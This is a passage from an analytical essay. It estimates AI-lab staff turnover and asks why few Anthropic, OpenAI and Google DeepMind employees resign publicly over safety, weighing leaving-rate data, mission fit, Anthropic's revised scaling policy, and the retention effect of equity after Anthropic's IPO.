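The formula doesn't give a reliable leaving rate for Google DeepMind. Average growth of 27 per cent gives a rate of about 2 per cent with the 2023 ratio and 27 per cent with the 2026 one. The lab's growth almost certainly slowed as its ratio fell, so a single average fits neither date. Its leaving rate need not have risen. If a lab always lost 5 per cent of its staff a year, its ratio would fall from 12 to 2 if its growth slowed from 55 per cent to 5 per cent.

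Some evidence suggests that weaker recruitment was part of the cause. DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26, though a share can also fall because rivals hire more. The latest ratio may also exaggerate the decline. Zeki compiled its data in August, so the third quarter was incomplete and included an unusually bad month for the lab.

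Anthropic's low rate partly reflects how new its staff are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee has been there for about nine months. A workforce that grows by 152 per cent a year doubles in about nine months, which is consistent with his estimate but doesn't independently confirm it, because Kedrosky also worked from the company's growth. New employees have had little time to grow disillusioned, or to try to change the company and give up. SignalFire's figure of 11 per cent is a better guide here because SignalFire followed people for two full years.

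### Ratios that don't fit

SignalFire's August 2025 report gave far lower ratios of hires to departures than Zeki's. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* lists them as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. The companies rank in the same order in both datasets, but Anthropic hired almost four times as many people per departure as OpenAI in Zeki's data, and only about a quarter more in SignalFire's.

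Some of the difference comes from what each firm counted. SignalFire counted software, infrastructure, data and machine-learning engineers, while Zeki also included research scientists. SignalFire's ratios cover roughly the year to August 2025, and its Google figure is for all of Google. But these differences can't account for the whole gap. At Zeki's growth rate, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that Anthropic lost about 90 per cent of the staff it started with in a year, which would contradict SignalFire's own finding that 80 per cent stay for two years. And if Anthropic's engineers left at 11 per cent a year, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that their number grew by only about 18 per cent while the company was more than doubling in size.

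At least one dataset must therefore be badly wrong about how many engineers Anthropic hired or lost. The error is more likely to be in SignalFire's ratios, because they are also inconsistent with the growth in Anthropic's total headcount. New hires may be slow to update their profiles, which would make a fast-growing lab seem to hire fewer people than it does. SignalFire does not give the numbers of hires and departures behind its ratios, so nobody outside the firm can check them.

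Such ratios are an unreliable measure of loyalty, as Meta's case shows. In May, Meta had the lowest retention of the four companies in SignalFire's comparison. In August, Semafor called it the best large technology company for hiring and retention because two engineers had joined for each one who left.

### Google DeepMind's losses in 2026

DeepMind lost many prominent people in the summer of 2026, but few of them cited safety. In June, Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, and Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his Character.ai team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. John Jumper left for Anthropic within days. He had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, and his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler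 and Alexander Pritzel soon followed him.

In August Jeff Dean left with three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to found Discovery Loop. That gives Dean an ordinary reason for leaving, though the Pentagon deal could have been another. The same afternoon Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab and became its chairman. David Silver, who had led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had left earlier that year to start his own company.

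Current and former employees gave Nolan several explanations for the exits. Rivals were making aggressive offers, and some colleagues wanted shares in labs that had yet to go public. Others were frustrated that Google had fallen behind. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines, and three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One engineer, who had long been working 60-hour weeks, said people were burning out. Google replied that people regularly move between technology companies. Alex Turner's resignation is the only one in Nolan's account that she attributes to an ethical or safety objection.

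Limits on publication were another grievance. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the lab's hiring position worsened over the same period. A former engineer, describing a wider disappointment, said, "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab". DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. This complaint is hard to separate from safety, because the new rules reportedly made it harder to publish research that could expose weaknesses in Google's products. Someone who left over the rules might describe much the same problem as one of academic freedom, commercial pressure or safety.

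Where people went is weak evidence of why they left. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent joined Anthropic, 21 per cent Meta and 14 per cent OpenAI. If most of them had left over safety, it would be odd for Meta to attract almost as many as Anthropic. But Axios lists responsible leadership among the factors that top researchers weigh, along with money, computing power and a lab's chances of leading the field. Some of those who chose Anthropic may have done so partly because of safety without saying so publicly.

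Some of the reported losses are also less dramatic than they appear. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left since it appeared in 2021. Nolan calls these losses heavy, but over five years they amount to about 11 per cent a year, almost exactly the rate SignalFire's figures imply for all DeepMind recruits.

The lab's number of specialists in language models and multimodal systems probably grew, though her article also reports a "net loss" of them. It bases this on their share of departures in the past year, 19.2 per cent, which was higher than their 15.6 per cent share of hires. But the lab was hiring about two people for each one who left, so about 31 of these specialists joined for every 19 who left. Their share of the staff may still have shrunk.

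### From leaving rates to public resignations

The table gives estimates of the fraction of leavers who resigned publicly over safety. They combine these leaving rates with the employee-years and the broad counts of public resignations estimated earlier. The first figure in each range uses Zeki's rate, as a share of average headcount, and the second uses SignalFire's.

| | OpenAI, 2024–2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
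|---|---|---|
| Employee-years | 3,300 | 3,200 |
| Yearly leaving rate | 14–18% | 4–11% |
| Estimated leavers | 460–590 | 130–350 |
| Public safety resignations, broad definition | 5 | 2 |
| Resignations per 100 leavers | 0.8–1.1 | 0.6–1.6 |

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly one in a hundred departing employees resigned publicly over safety. Anthropic had fewer such resignations per employee, but its lower overall departure rate is enough to explain the difference. People who left Anthropic may have been just as concerned about safety as those who left OpenAI, and just as willing to say so publicly.

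The same applies to Anthropic's lack of known cases before 2026. Anthropic would have lost between 80 and 220 people over 2,000 employee-years. If each of them had a one in a hundred chance of resigning publicly over safety, the chance of seeing no such resignations would be between 11 and 45 per cent.

These estimates are rough because they apply leaving rates from one period to headcounts from another, and because a single extra resignation at Anthropic would raise its share by half. Similar totals could also hide differences that offset each other, as with the imaginary Labs A and B. Even a rough estimate is impossible for Google DeepMind without a reliable headcount and a leaving rate for 2026.

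Neither SignalFire nor Zeki has published separate figures for safety staff or for people's motives, and a company-wide leaving rate would barely change even if many safety staff left. Suppose 300 of a lab's 5,000 employees work on safety and everyone leaves at 11 per cent a year. If the rate for safety staff tripled to 33 per cent, the lab would lose 66 more of them, but its overall rate would rise only to 12.3 per cent. An outsider working from LinkedIn profiles would probably miss the change. A better method, similar to Zeki's count of the AlphaFold2 authors, would be to take the names on a lab's safety papers from a given year and check how many of those people still work there.

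## Mission fit and the arrival of people from OpenAI

Many of Anthropic's safety-minded employees already believed, when they joined, that AI might cause a catastrophe and that careful developers should build it anyway, so learning that the work is dangerous gives them little reason to resign. Those who lose faith in the company also have trouble finding a lab they trust more, whereas worried staff at OpenAI could move to Anthropic. Both probably reduce the number of people who leave over safety. There is much less evidence that people leave for that reason and keep quiet to avoid helping less careful rivals.

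### Who moved, and the reasons they gave

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that they thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much and safety too little. Altman's biographer Keach Hagey found plenty of evidence for that account, but she also described a power struggle between Dario Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Amodei tried to limit Brockman's influence over GPT-2 and GPT-3, and often felt sidelined himself. The two also disagreed about the idea that OpenAI might one day sell AGI to governments, which Amodei found unacceptable.

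Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI had never given his team the resources it had promised. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, observed that Leike's new job sounded almost identical to his old one, and Leike wrote that he was joining to "continue the superalignment mission". Moving to Anthropic let him protest against OpenAI without giving up the research he cared about.

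John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, made the same move that August without protest. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He left Anthropic about five months later for a startup led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. His reason was still unclear when *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* (Goldman, 2025) reported the move.

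Jeff Wu moved to Anthropic in 2024 and Jacob Coxon in May 2026, and both have since left and criticised it. Three of these four recruits from OpenAI have now left Anthropic, which seems to count against the idea that people who have rejected one lab choose the next with care. But the sample is badly biased, because reporters mostly name arrivals who were already famous or who later quit. SignalFire's figures suggest that many more engineers made the same move without attracting attention.

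Some people move from Anthropic to OpenAI. In February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, became OpenAI's head of preparedness, a job that deals with severe risks. VKTR quotes his announcement, in which he warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was not much time to do the work. He presumably thought he could do more about those risks at OpenAI.

### Workers who share a mission

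An employee who believes in an employer's purpose gets something from the job besides pay. The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak worked out how this affects pay and effort in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). They mainly had schools, charities and public services in mind, but their reasoning also applies to a company that recruits people to make AI safe.

In a simple version of their model, a worker chooses an effort level e, which is also the probability that a project succeeds. Effort costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer, who pays a bonus b for it. If the worker shares the mission, success is worth a further θ to her. She does best by setting e = b + θ. The employer, knowing this, does best by setting b = (π − θ)/2, provided π is larger than θ. The table shows the results for π = 0.8, leaving out any basic wage. Its last column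 extends the model to a worker who has stopped believing in the mission but whose bonus is still the one set for a believer.

| | Indifferent worker (θ = 0) | Believer (θ = 0.4) | Former believer (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effort | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value of the job to the worker, after the cost of effort | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The believer works 50% harder than the indifferent worker, for half the bonus. She also has good reason to stay, because a job with an employer whose mission she doesn't share would be worth only 0.08 to her. But if she stops believing, her current job is worth 0.02 and she would be better off leaving, unless she has another reason to stay, such as valuable shares. A shared mission therefore gives people a strong reason to stay for as long as they believe in it, and an employer who changes the mission risks losing them. Besley and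 Ghatak also warned that organisations staffed this way can become conservative and resist innovation.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that has long worked on AI risk. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as setting an example in testing for danger and sharing credible evidence of it. He also said he might work there even if the company did more harm than good overall, provided that his own work helped.

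Someone who reasons like this has accepted, before starting work, much of what they would write in a resignation letter. Coxon's critics inside the company could not easily have called him misinformed, because two senior colleagues agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If concern alone made people resign, the most concerned employees would probably leave before they became senior.

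Shared beliefs can also make private doubts harder to act on. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes working at Anthropic in a junior role from October 2022 to May 2023. Within about two months he felt the company was not doing what mattered. But he found his colleagues brilliant and the leadership responsive to criticism, and he could not win any of the arguments. He concluded at the time that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. This is one person's memory of a small company, but it suggests some people stay because they can't refute the case for staying, rather than because they believe it.

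### Nowhere safer to go

When Leike left OpenAI, he kept his research programme and his access to frontier models. An Anthropic researcher who resigns over safety would probably lose both, unless they could join another lab that seemed to them at least as careful. Alternatives outside the labs include METR, which Josh Engels joined from Google DeepMind. Lazzaro suggested in 2024 that governments might attract people disillusioned with the industry, but acknowledged that they couldn't match its salaries.

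Anthropic's reputation for safety reduces exits from Anthropic and increases them at OpenAI. Part of the gap in resignations may therefore reflect where staff can go rather than how well either lab handles risk. If a new lab opened with a better reputation than Anthropic's, Anthropic might lose more people over safety even if it hadn't changed. Reputation also affects recruitment. Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than joining some of its competitors, although he did not endorse everything it had done.

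The lack of a safer lab to move to can't explain Google DeepMind's low number of public safety resignations before 2026, because its staff could also move to Anthropic, and many did. It hasn't kept everyone at Anthropic either. Coxon had already worked at both companies and left frontier AI altogether, and Scandinaro was willing to go to OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left.

### Silence to avoid helping rivals

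A person who leaves Anthropic over safety might still prefer it to OpenAI, Google or Meta, and worry that public criticism would make it lose customers, recruits or influence in Washington. That would reduce public resignations but not departures. Some people do think this way. Hagey reported that people at Anthropic see it as a "healthier alternative" to OpenAI, which they compare to the tobacco industry. A reader of the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in 2026 that the AI safety community was punishing Anthropic for breaking promises more than it punished OpenAI for laughing at the idea of safety.

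Carlsmith's list of arguments against joining included the related worry that concentrating safety-minded people at one company might affect their willingness to criticise it. He called the general problem of concentration "a real concern". Many people elsewhere in the field have friends at Anthropic or hope to work there, so they may also hesitate to criticise it.

But none of this is testimony from someone who resigned and kept quiet to protect the company. Such testimony would be hard to find, because explaining the silence publicly would do the damage that the silence was meant to prevent. Ivan Vendrov is an example of delay, since he published his doubts more than three years after the events he describes, but the reason he gives for leaving things out is the confidentiality agreements he signed. The large audience for Coxon's criticism also shows that a reputation for safety can make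 speaking out more tempting, because a critic of Anthropic is more likely to be heard.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff an unusually clear reason to question the mission when it dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement the required safeguards in time. It had made that commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. That version required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Williams and Freund compare the new version with the previous ones in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

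| Subject | Before | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if required safeguards are missing, with an escape clause if competitors do not match them | No commitment to pause |
| Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Protection against attackers backed by states, at higher levels of capability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommendation to the whole industry, with a higher threshold |
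| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. Anthropic (2026) argued that the old approach had depended on tests that proved inconclusive and governments that were slow to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, report another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean a pause. They came to see the revision more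 favourably than they had at first, but still thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

Many outsiders objected, and Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. He also called it unworkable, but he thought Anthropic should answer for breaking a promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said he had never believed in the policy. Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but worried that danger could now rise gradually without setting off an alarm at any point.

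Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, raised the point most relevant to resignations: Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the commitments had played some role, but thought earlier talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. Anthropic's models had since become some of the most capable in the world. So by early 2026 the company had moved away from two things that had persuaded safety-minded people to join.

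In Besley and Ghatak's terms, that should have led some believers to stop believing in the mission. Yet no known public resignation gave the revision as its reason. Mrinank Sharma, who announced his departure earlier the same month, did not mention it as a reason, though he could have known it was coming, because Thomas said that drafts had been widely visible to staff for at least three months. Coxon joined Anthropic about three months after the new policy took effect, so the promise had already been broken when he arrived.

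The simplest explanation is that most employees were attached to something other than the promise to pause. Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original policy, but thought the new version was better. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, agreed that voluntary slowdowns were no longer a plausible first step towards a multilateral agreement. Hubinger, who had once dismissed a critic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", also stayed. If the mission is to keep a careful developer at the frontier, a pledge to leave the frontier was always in tension with it, and dropping the pledge may have reassured some people.

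The slow pace of the change also helped. According to Thomas, staff could join early discussions of something like the new policy from January 2025, which gave opponents a year to argue before they had to decide whether to leave. Anyone who wanted to leave had no obvious lab to go to. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulators.

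A handful of safety researchers could have quit over the revision without saying so publicly, but a large walkout is unlikely. If 30 people had quit and each had a one in ten chance of giving the reason publicly, the chance of hearing from none of them would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. For ten people it would be 35 per cent.

### Growth and the stock-market listing

Anthropic had about 2,300 employees in December 2025, according to Kahn, and has more than 5,000 now, so more than half of its staff must have joined within the past year. Many of the recent hires work in sales, marketing or customer support, and they may have chosen Anthropic for the same reasons people choose any successful technology company.

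Even in the early days, not everyone had joined for safety. Vendrov, who worked there when the office held about 40 people, recalls someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some were there to build cool things, and after an awkward pause the subject changed. In a company of 5,000, the same reply would probably not be awkward.

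The argument over this became public when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Three former employees told Nolan about the company's struggle to keep a safety-conscious culture, and two other people familiar with the company backed them up. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI, and Coxon spoke to them. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed."

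A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic had set out to create "a race to the top on safety", showing that a developer could be careful and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. Neither this statement of aims nor Adler's remark settles whether newer employees share those aims. Adler worked at OpenAI, and he was talking about which company is most dangerous. A lab could have the strongest safety culture in the industry and still be the most likely to cause a disaster if its models were far enough ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) takes roughly this position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calling Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

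The former employees are better placed to judge the culture. They are also a small piece of evidence for muting, because they gave their criticisms to a reporter anonymously. Nolan does not say that they left because of the decline in culture, and they may have had legal or financial reasons to stay anonymous. Still, if other leavers feel the same way, public resignations will understate discontent at Anthropic.

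If a growing share of Anthropic's staff had never thought much about AI risk, the diluted culture might make early recruits who joined for safety more likely to leave, but the company-wide rate of safety resignations could still fall. A low rate would then be a sign of indifference, which looks the same as mission fit in a company-wide count.

The split with the wider AI safety community may matter more. Someone who now thinks that Anthropic is as dangerous as its rivals, or more so, has no reason to protect it by keeping quiet. Good relations with that community also brought Anthropic recruits who already accepted its reasoning. If those relations stay bad, mission fit should weaken for both reasons, and public exits by safety staff should become more common from 2026 onwards. One strict case in 2026 fits that prediction, but a single case is far too little evidence to confirm it.

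### Science as a mission at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's staff often had a mission too, but for many of them it was open-ended research, which helps explain why they resented the limits on publication so much. In Besley and Ghatak's model it makes no difference what the mission is, so a scientist who can no longer publish freely should be as likely to leave as a safety researcher whose warnings go unheard. But the scientist's resignation wouldn't count as one over safety, which may be part of why DeepMind had so few public safety resignations before 2026.

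Only a minority of DeepMind's staff had joined mainly to work on safety. That minority accounts for a large share of the public exits: three of the five people who resigned publicly in 2026 (Alex Turner, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels) worked on AI safety. Engels had chosen DeepMind over Anthropic and OpenAI, so DeepMind also had the kind of mission fit found at Anthropic, on a smaller scale.

DeepMind also had an ethical mission that went beyond any one team. Yudkowsky, who rarely praises AI companies, credits Demis Hassabis with turning down higher offers and selling to Google because the deal included an ethics board, and he blames Google for not honoring the agreement. The Pentagon deal of 2026 was a change of mission for staff who had counted on limits to military use, and this time people resigned publicly.

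Google's military contract probably caused more unrest than Anthropic's change to the RSP because it committed Google to supplying technology for uses that some employees had believed it would refuse. Anthropic withdrew a promise about its future conduct but kept its existing safeguards. Employees could disagree about whether that promise had ever been realistic, but a signed contract with a military customer left less room for disagreement. Google's objectors could also move to Anthropic, which had refused similar terms from the Pentagon.

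## Pay and equity as reasons to stay

Anthropic's shares rose so fast in 2025 and 2026 that someone who resigned could give up shares worth several times what the company had originally promised them. That probably keeps some worried employees there, and it may partly explain Anthropic's low turnover. It can't explain why Google DeepMind had so few public safety resignations before 2026, because DeepMind's staff receive Alphabet shares, which they can sell as soon as they own them. OpenAI's shares were also very valuable, but people there still resigned publicly.

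### How shares hold an employee

Technology companies commonly grant new employees shares that vest over four years. Nothing vests in the first year, a quarter vests on the first anniversary (the cliff), and the rest vests monthly or quarterly. Anyone who leaves keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. At a steady share price, the cost of leaving is highest just before the cliff and drops by a quarter the day after.

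Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its staff can own shares worth millions and have nobody to sell them to. A company-run share sale gives them some cash, which makes them less dependent on the shares they have yet to earn. Anthropic has run at least two. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 the company offered to buy up to 20 per cent of each person's shares, capped at $2 million, from people with at least two years' service. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reported that in 2026 outside investors offered to buy $5–6 billion of shares from people with at least one year's service. Both sales were open to former employees, so people with enough service could quit and still sell, but newer staff had a reason to stay until they qualified.

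An initial public offering (IPO) eventually lets everyone sell their shares. It also removes a cost for people with options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). Employees who leave often have only about three months to use their options, and before a listing they may have to pay for the shares and the tax on them without being able to sell any. Options make up much of the wealth at Anthropic. Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026) puts the paper gains of its option holders at $119 billion at the end of September.

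A lock-up bars existing shareholders from selling for a set time after the IPO. Anthropic's applies to current and former employees for the same length of time, so it isn't in itself a reason to stay. The main financial penalty for leaving is still the loss of unvested shares.

### What a grant became worth

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Dataconomy reported a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) reported $965 billion in May, when it raised another $65 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, and Nolan puts the company's market value at that price at about $1.76 trillion.

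The table shows a hypothetical employee who received a $1 million grant at the $183 billion valuation, vesting over four years with a one-year cliff. The figures are before tax and assume that Anthropic issued no new shares after the grant.

| Valuation | Whole grant | Three quarters, unvested after one year |
|---|---|---|
| $183 billion (September 2025) | $1.0m | $0.75m |
| $965 billion (May 2026) | $5.3m | $4.0m |
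| $1.5 trillion (IPO price, November 2026) | $8.2m | $6.1m |
| $1.76 trillion (first-day close) | $9.6m | $7.2m |

If this person left in September 2026, when the latest valuation was $965 billion, they would keep shares worth $1.3 million and give up about $4 million. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic was then advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers. The forfeited shares would be worth ten to twelve years of that pay.

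The real figure is somewhat lower because Anthropic has issued new shares. The February round valued the company at $350 billion before the new investment and $380 billion after it, so existing holders' share of the company shrank by about 8 per cent. The May round reduced it by another 7 per cent. After both rounds, the grant is worth about $4.5 million and the departing employee gives up $3.4 million. Shares issued to other employees would reduce both figures further.

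Anthropic's share price fell 24 per cent soon after the listing, from $97.17 at the first day's close to a low of $73.85. Some reports suggest a larger fall. Nolan wrote in late November that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion, which looks like a drop of more than 40 per cent from $1.76 trillion, but the two figures almost certainly use different share counts. At $97.17 a share, $1.76 trillion implies about 18.1 billion shares, including those that Anthropic may still issue to option holders and others. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts only 13.4 billion outstanding. At $73.85, the smaller count gives $990 billion and the larger one $1.34 trillion.

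The shares have since more than recovered. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and traded near $120 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). An employee with unvested shares now has more to lose by leaving than on the day of the listing.

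### Who has most to lose

The rise in share price since they joined is what keeps employees from leaving, because a rival can offer a new grant to replace the original one. A new $1 million grant over four years would give the employee in the example $250,000 a year in shares, while the old grant vests at $1.3 million a year. Someone who joined Anthropic after the May round has seen a much smaller rise, so a rival could match their grant far more easily.

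Recent recruits face a different problem, because under a standard one-year vesting cliff, employees who leave within their first year get no shares. Median tenure at Anthropic is about nine months, so more than half of its staff would leave with no shares under such a cliff. Jacob Coxon, who resigned after four months, would also have left with none.

Money probably gives the longest-serving employees the least reason to stay. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or $44 million each on average. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. People that rich don't need their unvested shares. If many of them are seriously worried about AI risk and still don't leave, money is unlikely to be the main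 reason they stay.

Dario Amodei reportedly worries about how such sums affect Anthropic's ability to keep people who are committed to its mission. Interviewers have begun asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up AI for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had honestly said he would not be happy. Others can easily give the answer they think Anthropic wants, so the question probably screens out few people who come for the money.

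### Donation matching

Anthropic also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, and about half of the staff take part. It gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. The match for new recruits covers up to 25 per cent of their grant, according to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*. Anthropic's older job advertisements offered the three-for-one match on up to half of a grant.

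This makes leaving costly even for people who intend to give their money away. The next table shows what happens when someone forfeits $4 million of unvested shares after pledging as much as the terms allow. It assumes that Anthropic matches pledged shares only once they vest.

| | Older terms: half pledged, matched 3 to 1 | Newer terms: a quarter pledged, matched 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to the employee | $2m | $3m |
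| Pledged shares lost to charity | $2m | $1m |
| Company match lost to charity | $6m | $1m |
| Total lost to charity | $8m | $2m |

An employee on the older terms who resigned over safety would deprive charities of $8 million, possibly including groups that work on AI safety. Someone with mild doubts about Anthropic could reasonably decide to stay and donate. This reason to stay is much weaker for anyone who thinks their own work makes a catastrophe noticeably more likely, since no plausible donation would make up for that. Pledging also means the employee personally loses less money by leaving, because they were never going to keep the pledged half.

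Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares under the scheme, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matches. That averages 2.3 matching shares for each one pledged, so about 65 per cent of the pledged stock must be on the three-for-one terms. Charities also have to wait for now. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

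### Alphabet shares

A DeepMind employee who leaves also loses unvested shares. But Alphabet's stock trades every day, so rivals know what it would cost to replace those shares. Alphabet was already one of the world's largest companies, so nobody who joined DeepMind in September 2025 could have expected their grant to quintuple in value by the following May.

That made shares in unlisted rivals attractive, which is one reason DeepMind staff gave Nolan for the 2026 departures. Anthropic is now listed and can no longer offer pre-IPO shares, but OpenAI still can.

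Unvested shares do not explain why DeepMind has had few public safety resignations. If equity were the main thing preventing such resignations, DeepMind should have had more of them than Anthropic before 2026, but it had only Geoffrey Hinton's borderline case in 2023. High salaries may have kept some people there.

### Studies of options and turnover

Research on ordinary companies suggests that unvested equity keeps people in their jobs, at least for a time. In *The Option to Quit* (2018), the economists Sevinc Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep studied American firms that gave large option grants to much of their workforce. Growing companies may both grant more options and be nicer places to work, so a simple comparison could mislead. The economists therefore also looked at unexpected changes in the value of unvested options, and found evidence that the options themselves reduced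 turnover.

The options mostly postponed departures. In the third year after the grant, turnover rose by as much as it had fallen in total before then. Anthropic hired more than half of its staff within the past year, so if it follows the same pattern, part of its low turnover reflects departures postponed until around 2028 or 2029.

Torsten Jochem, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner found a larger effect among chief executives in *Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (2018). A change in American accounting rules led 723 firms to remove the vesting periods on existing options. Their chief executives could then take a third more options with them if they left, and the share who left voluntarily each year rose from 6 to 19 per cent. The timing of the removals depended largely on when each firm's financial year ended, so unhappy executives are unlikely to have prompted them.

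Neither study covers people who think their employer's product might kill everyone. Money may matter less to them than to a typical employee, but the studies strongly suggest that it still matters somewhat.

### OpenAI as a test

OpenAI's staff also had a lot to lose. Huxiu reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each. Yet by the end of that year OpenAI had seen more public safety resignations than Anthropic, and its staff left at a higher rate.

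Anthropic's staff may have had more to lose because their shares rose faster, but those shares also lowered the cost of leaving OpenAI. An OpenAI researcher who moved to Anthropic in 2024 gave up one valuable grant but received another at a company that would be valued at $965 billion two years later. Jan Leike may well have become richer by resigning in protest. An Anthropic researcher who resigns over safety and joins a nonprofit doesn't get a replacement grant, and neither did the people who left OpenAI for work outside the labs.

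The timing of the retention figures slightly weakens the equity explanation, because Anthropic's retention was already unusually high before its employees' holdings reached the much higher values of 2026. The Anthropic recruits SignalFire followed had finished their second year by early 2025, when the company was worth at most $61.5 billion. Their grants had probably already grown many times over, though, so equity could still have helped to keep them.

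Anthropic's lower leaving rate is enough to account for its fewer public exits per employee. Equity is probably only one cause of that lower rate, along with mission fit and the lack of a safer lab to join.

### Shares as a reason for silence

A former employee has no unvested shares left to lose, but may still own vested ones. If they hold $10 million of Anthropic stock, a 1 per cent fall in the price costs them $100,000. But one person's criticism is unlikely to cause a lasting fall. The price rose from $73.85 to almost $120 in less than two weeks, and the effect of a single resignation letter would be hard to detect among swings of that size.

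Fear of losing the shares, or the chance to sell them, is a better reason for silence. A private company can influence who takes part in share sales, and OpenAI went further by threatening the vested equity of departing employees who would not sign its exit terms. Anthropic let former staff into both of its sales, but they could not be sure of being invited to the next one, so they had a reason to avoid annoying the company. Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation* relays a Bloomberg report that employees sold less in 2026 than investors wanted to buy, because they were holding on for the IPO. Many people therefore still had large holdings when Anthropic listed.

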